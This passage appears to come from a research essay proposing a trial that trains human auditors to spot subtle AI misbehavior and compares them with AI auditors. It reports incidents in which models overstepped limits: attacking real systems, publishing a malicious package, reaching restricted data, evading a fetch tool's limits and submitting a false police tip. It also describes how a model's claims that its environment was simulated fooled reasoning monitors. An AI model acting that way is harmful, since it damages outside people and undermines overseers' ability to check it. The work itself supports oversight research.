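Here c measures how much one course's advantage over the other varies from case to case, on the same scale as d'. For 80% power, the total must be no more than (0.3 ÷ 2.8)², or about 0.0115. If c is 0.3, the second term is 0.003 and each group needs about 52 auditors. If c is 0.6, the second term alone is 0.012, which exceeds the limit however many auditors take part.

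The solution is to use more cases, though no single auditor has to read them all. If each person gets a random 60 of each kind from a pool of 240 subtle replies and 240 honest ones, a c of 0.3 would require about 41 people per group. The cases have to differ in substance, because ten rewordings of the lunch-van plan would add little precision. Anthropic makes a similar point about experiments in which it questioned a model repeatedly at the same moments of a transcript. More samples from the same actions would have added little precision, because such samples resemble one another.

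### Moving further from the training cases

The replies in the main test are new, but they come from the same models and designers as the training replies. Further tests can change one more thing at a time.

| Test | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The case | A plan to open a second bakery |
| 2 | The source model | Replies from a model family that no group saw in training |
| 3 | The method of production | Replies from a model with a planted habit of deferring to users, instead of edited replies |
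| 4 | The misbehavior | A false report that the log contradicts |
| 5 | The origin of the fault | Misbehavior that nobody planted or requested |

Tests 2 to 4 could have 20 bad and 20 good cases each and fill another session of about four hours. With so few cases, a group of 38 would have 80% power only for gains of about 0.37 or more. Researchers should compare the groups within each test and be wary of comparing d' between tests. A low d' on test 3 may only mean that its cases are harder, as the StyleGAN2 faces were for the people Chen and colleagues trained.

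Failure on test 2 would be serious because auditors regularly have to work with new models. Failure on test 4 would be less surprising, since the cochlear-implant users who practiced on four emotions did not consistently improve on others. If auditors failed test 4, an employer could train them on each kind of misbehavior separately.

Test 3 has already exposed a weakness in AI auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues gave theirs a tool in which a second model writes varied openings for the model under investigation to continue. With it, the AI auditor's rate of identifying the hidden behavior rose from 35.5% to 58.0%. The gains came mostly from models that had learned their behavior from invented documents, where the success rate reached 86.6% in one set. The gains were modest for models that had learned from demonstrations, and largely disappeared when those models had also gone through the stronger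 form of training against confessing. Anyone who had tested the tool only on models trained on documents would have greatly overestimated it. A course for human auditors could likewise succeed mainly on models trained in one way.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, offer a useful comparison with machines for test 4. They trained small networks to recognize lies told by four language models, then tested them on kinds of lie that were missing from the training. Making the networks larger helped with the unfamiliar lies, but showing them more of a model's internal activity did not always help. They also note that existing lie detectors are especially likely to fail when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. A human would fail there too, so every bad case in test 4 should include enough evidence to show the misbehavior. Otherwise, a poor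 score might not be due to the training.

Some of the cases could come from existing simulations. In a follow-up to its work on agentic misalignment, in which models pursue their own aims against a user's instructions, Anthropic describes agents that alter records, hide a code change or mislabel a transcript.

### Cases that nobody planted

Test 5 is the closest to an auditor's job. It is also the hardest to build, because someone has to work out what happened in a real incident and may later change their mind, whereas a researcher who plants a fault knows that it is there.

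In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. By September Anthropic had read the models' reasoning more thoroughly, interrupted the transcripts to question the models, rerun edited versions and examined their internal activity. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

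In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

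A test that asked in July whether the model had made an innocent mistake would have marked auditors wrong for giving the answer accepted in September. But nobody had to revise the fact that the model had uploaded the package, so researchers should score auditors mainly on whether they notice what the model did. Sabotage and deception also depend on what the model intended or had information about, so a panel of experts would have to label those cases, using reruns and follow-up questions that the test-takers don't see. Keeping only the cases on which the panel agrees would make the labels more trustworthy, but it would also make the test easier than real auditing by removing the most ambiguous cases.

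Severe incidents are also too scarce to fill a test. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as severe. Those four involved seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours. Researchers could cut the runs into excerpts, but excerpts from the same run wouldn't be independent cases.

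Another incident offers better comparisons. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns an exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organizations. The other 34 runs might serve as benign comparisons once someone has checked them. All the runs involve the same model and task, so auditors could not pick out the bad ones by topic, but the test would cover only that model and task.

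Milder incidents are closer to the subtle cases that auditors need to practice on. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

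Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in these cases. Its report omits the organizations' names and some of the detail, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. As a result, only Anthropic or an outside evaluator with access to the transcripts could turn the incidents into test cases.

One of the sensitive forms was a police tip line. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it submitted a tip about an unsolved homicide. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model as writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and adds that the model left the name and contact fields empty.

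The statement was false, since Claude had seen nobody. It is harder to tell whether the model was deceiving the police or filling in a form as an exercise. An auditor should get credit for spotting the false statement and the real recipient without having to answer that question. Unclear instructions can also make a case harder to judge. A summary on a Korean forum for programmers, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), reports Anthropic's view that some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the targets and permitted actions. Test-takers should therefore see the instructions the model received.

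None of the four kinds is sycophancy, so if auditors trained on sycophancy did badly with these incidents, the reason could be that the misbehavior was unfamiliar or that the cases arose naturally. A cleaner test would pair replies from the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 with the earlier version's replies to the same questions, if OpenAI or its users kept enough of the update's replies. For any of these incidents, researchers should ask participants what they have already read. Anthropic has published the whole Mythos 5 transcript, for instance, so it is better suited to training than to testing.

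### Ways to misread the results

People can learn during a test even if nobody tells them the answers. Psychologists showed this with patterns of nine dots. Students first looked at 40 patterns, all heavily distorted versions of one central pattern that they never saw. They then judged whether new patterns belonged to the same family. Normally people accept the central pattern most often, as if they had worked out what the family had in common. But when the researchers picked one distorted pattern at random and filled the test with repeats and near copies of it, students accepted that pattern 71% of the time and the central one only 58%. The shift appeared within the first ten judgments.

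The main test has 60 subtle sycophantic replies that share a few cues, so people who trained only on exaggerated cases might learn to recognize subtle ones during the test. Researchers would mistake that for transfer. Learning during the test could also shrink a real difference between fading and subtle-only training, as every group catches up. Since each auditor gets the replies in a different random order, researchers can compare the groups on only the first 20 replies, though with less precision. They can also check whether the guidance group, which started without practice, improves from the first half of the test to the second.

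The opposite mistake is to overlook transfer that appears later. Training sometimes doesn't improve people's initial performance on a new kind of case but helps them learn it faster. Suppose the fading and guidance groups both start with a d' of 1.0 on sabotage. With feedback, the fading group reaches 1.5 after 20 cases and the guidance group after 60. A test without feedback would show no transfer, and an average over all 60 cases would make the faster learning look like a head start. To tell the two apart, researchers can end the trial with a block that includes feedback and fit a curve to each person's case-by-case answers, estimating starting level and speed of improvement separately. Faster learning would be useful to employers who plant known cases in live work, since they can give auditors feedback on those cases. Without feedback on the job, auditors might never benefit from it.

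Training and test replies can also share a giveaway, which would let trainees do well on the test replies without learning the real cue. To check for this, researchers can fit the crude program described earlier to the training replies and then run it on the test replies. If it succeeds there too, trainees may have found the same shortcut. Tests 2 and 3 offer another check, provided that their designers didn't include the same giveaway.

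A trial with volunteers may not predict how professionals would respond. Volunteers have more to learn, so an exaggerated example might teach them a cue that working auditors have known for years. Or professionals might gain more, as the super-recognizers did from training on AI faces. Researchers could repeat the main comparison with professionals, but there aren't many of them. With 12 in each group, the trial would have 80% power only to detect a gain of about 0.53 or more. A short test before training would help by letting researchers adjust for each person's initial skill.

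Finally, everyone should take another test with new replies a month later, before the block with feedback, because a gain that lasts one day wouldn't justify four hours of training. The groups' ranking could reverse by then. In the melanoma study by Roads and colleagues, people who started with easy images forgot less about easy and medium ones. Each participant would spend about 16 hours on the trial, so wages for 152 people at $30 an hour would total about $73,000.

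### What each result would mean

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Fading beats subtle-only training on subtle cases | Exaggeration taught something that the same time on subtle cases did not. |
| The two are about equal, and both beat written guidance | Practice helps, but exaggeration is optional. The employer can choose the cheaper course. |
| Subtle-only training beats fading | The exaggerated cases took time away from better practice. |
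| Training on exaggerated cases raises d' only on exaggerated cases | Trainees learned to recognize flagrant misbehavior, and the skill did not carry over. |
| Training on exaggerated cases works as well as subtle-only training on subtle cases | One or two obvious examples may be enough to reveal the cue. |
| Written guidance does as well as the other courses | The trainees needed the information and gained little from practice. |
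| A group flags more cases, but its d' is unchanged | Its threshold fell. It will catch more misbehavior and accuse more honest models. |
| d' rises, but auditors name the wrong fault | They are probably using a giveaway. |
| The gain disappears with a new model or method of production | They learned the style of the training cases. |
| Nothing changes at first, but one group then learns faster with feedback | The course prepared people to learn and needs practice on live cases to follow it. |

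Even if the fading and subtle-only groups had exactly the same average in a trial of this size, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.21 to +0.21. That would rule out a gain of 0.3 on the cases in the test, but not a gain of 0.15, which might still be worth having if exaggerated cases were easy to make.

Several of these results can occur together. For example, fading might both raise d' on new cases and lower the threshold. The employer could then keep the course and correct the threshold separately.

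### Comparing trained people with AI auditors

AI systems already read far more transcripts than people can, so an employer will want to know what trained humans add. The trial should therefore include the best AI auditor available at the time, judging the same replies with the same materials and scoring. The AI auditor that Sheshadri and colleagues tested ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the strongest models of late 2026. It also made ten guesses about each hidden behavior and succeeded if any was right, which would give it an unfair advantage over a person limited to one.

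The human groups should then judge a further set of replies with the AI auditor's suspicion scores and reasons in front of them. Under the bell-curve model, the best possible combination of an AI auditor and a person has a d' of:

√[(A² + P² − 2rAP) ÷ (1 − r²)]

A and P are the separate d' values of the AI auditor and the person. The correlation r is 0 if they misjudge unrelated cases and approaches 1 as they misjudge more of the same ones. Suppose the AI auditor has a d' of 2, and training raises the person's from 1.0 to 1.3.

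| Overlap in their errors | AI auditor alone | With the person before training | With the person after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (r = 0) | 2.00 | 2.24 | 2.39 |
| Moderate (r = 0.5) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.03 |

So a gain of 0.3 for people working alone shrinks to 0.15 when they work with an AI auditor whose errors are unrelated to theirs, and nearly vanishes when the errors overlap moderately. A course that only makes people better at cases the AI auditor already catches would be close to useless, however well they scored without the AI auditor.

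Real teams may do worse than the formula allows. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools which surfaced accurate evidence still failed to help their AI auditor, which sometimes underused the tool, missed the relevant evidence, or failed to draw the right conclusion from it. One tool, meant to push the model under investigation toward honesty, cut the auditor's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. A person reading a long AI-written report could have the same problems, so researchers have to directly measure how well people audit with AI help.

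The researchers running the trial should also report separately on the replies that the AI auditor gets wrong. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents from the hacking exercises, those that review a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's repeated statements that its environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior. People might also accept such statements, particularly if they read the reasoning before the actions. To test this, the trial could give half the auditors the log of actions first and the model's explanation only after they reach a provisional verdict.
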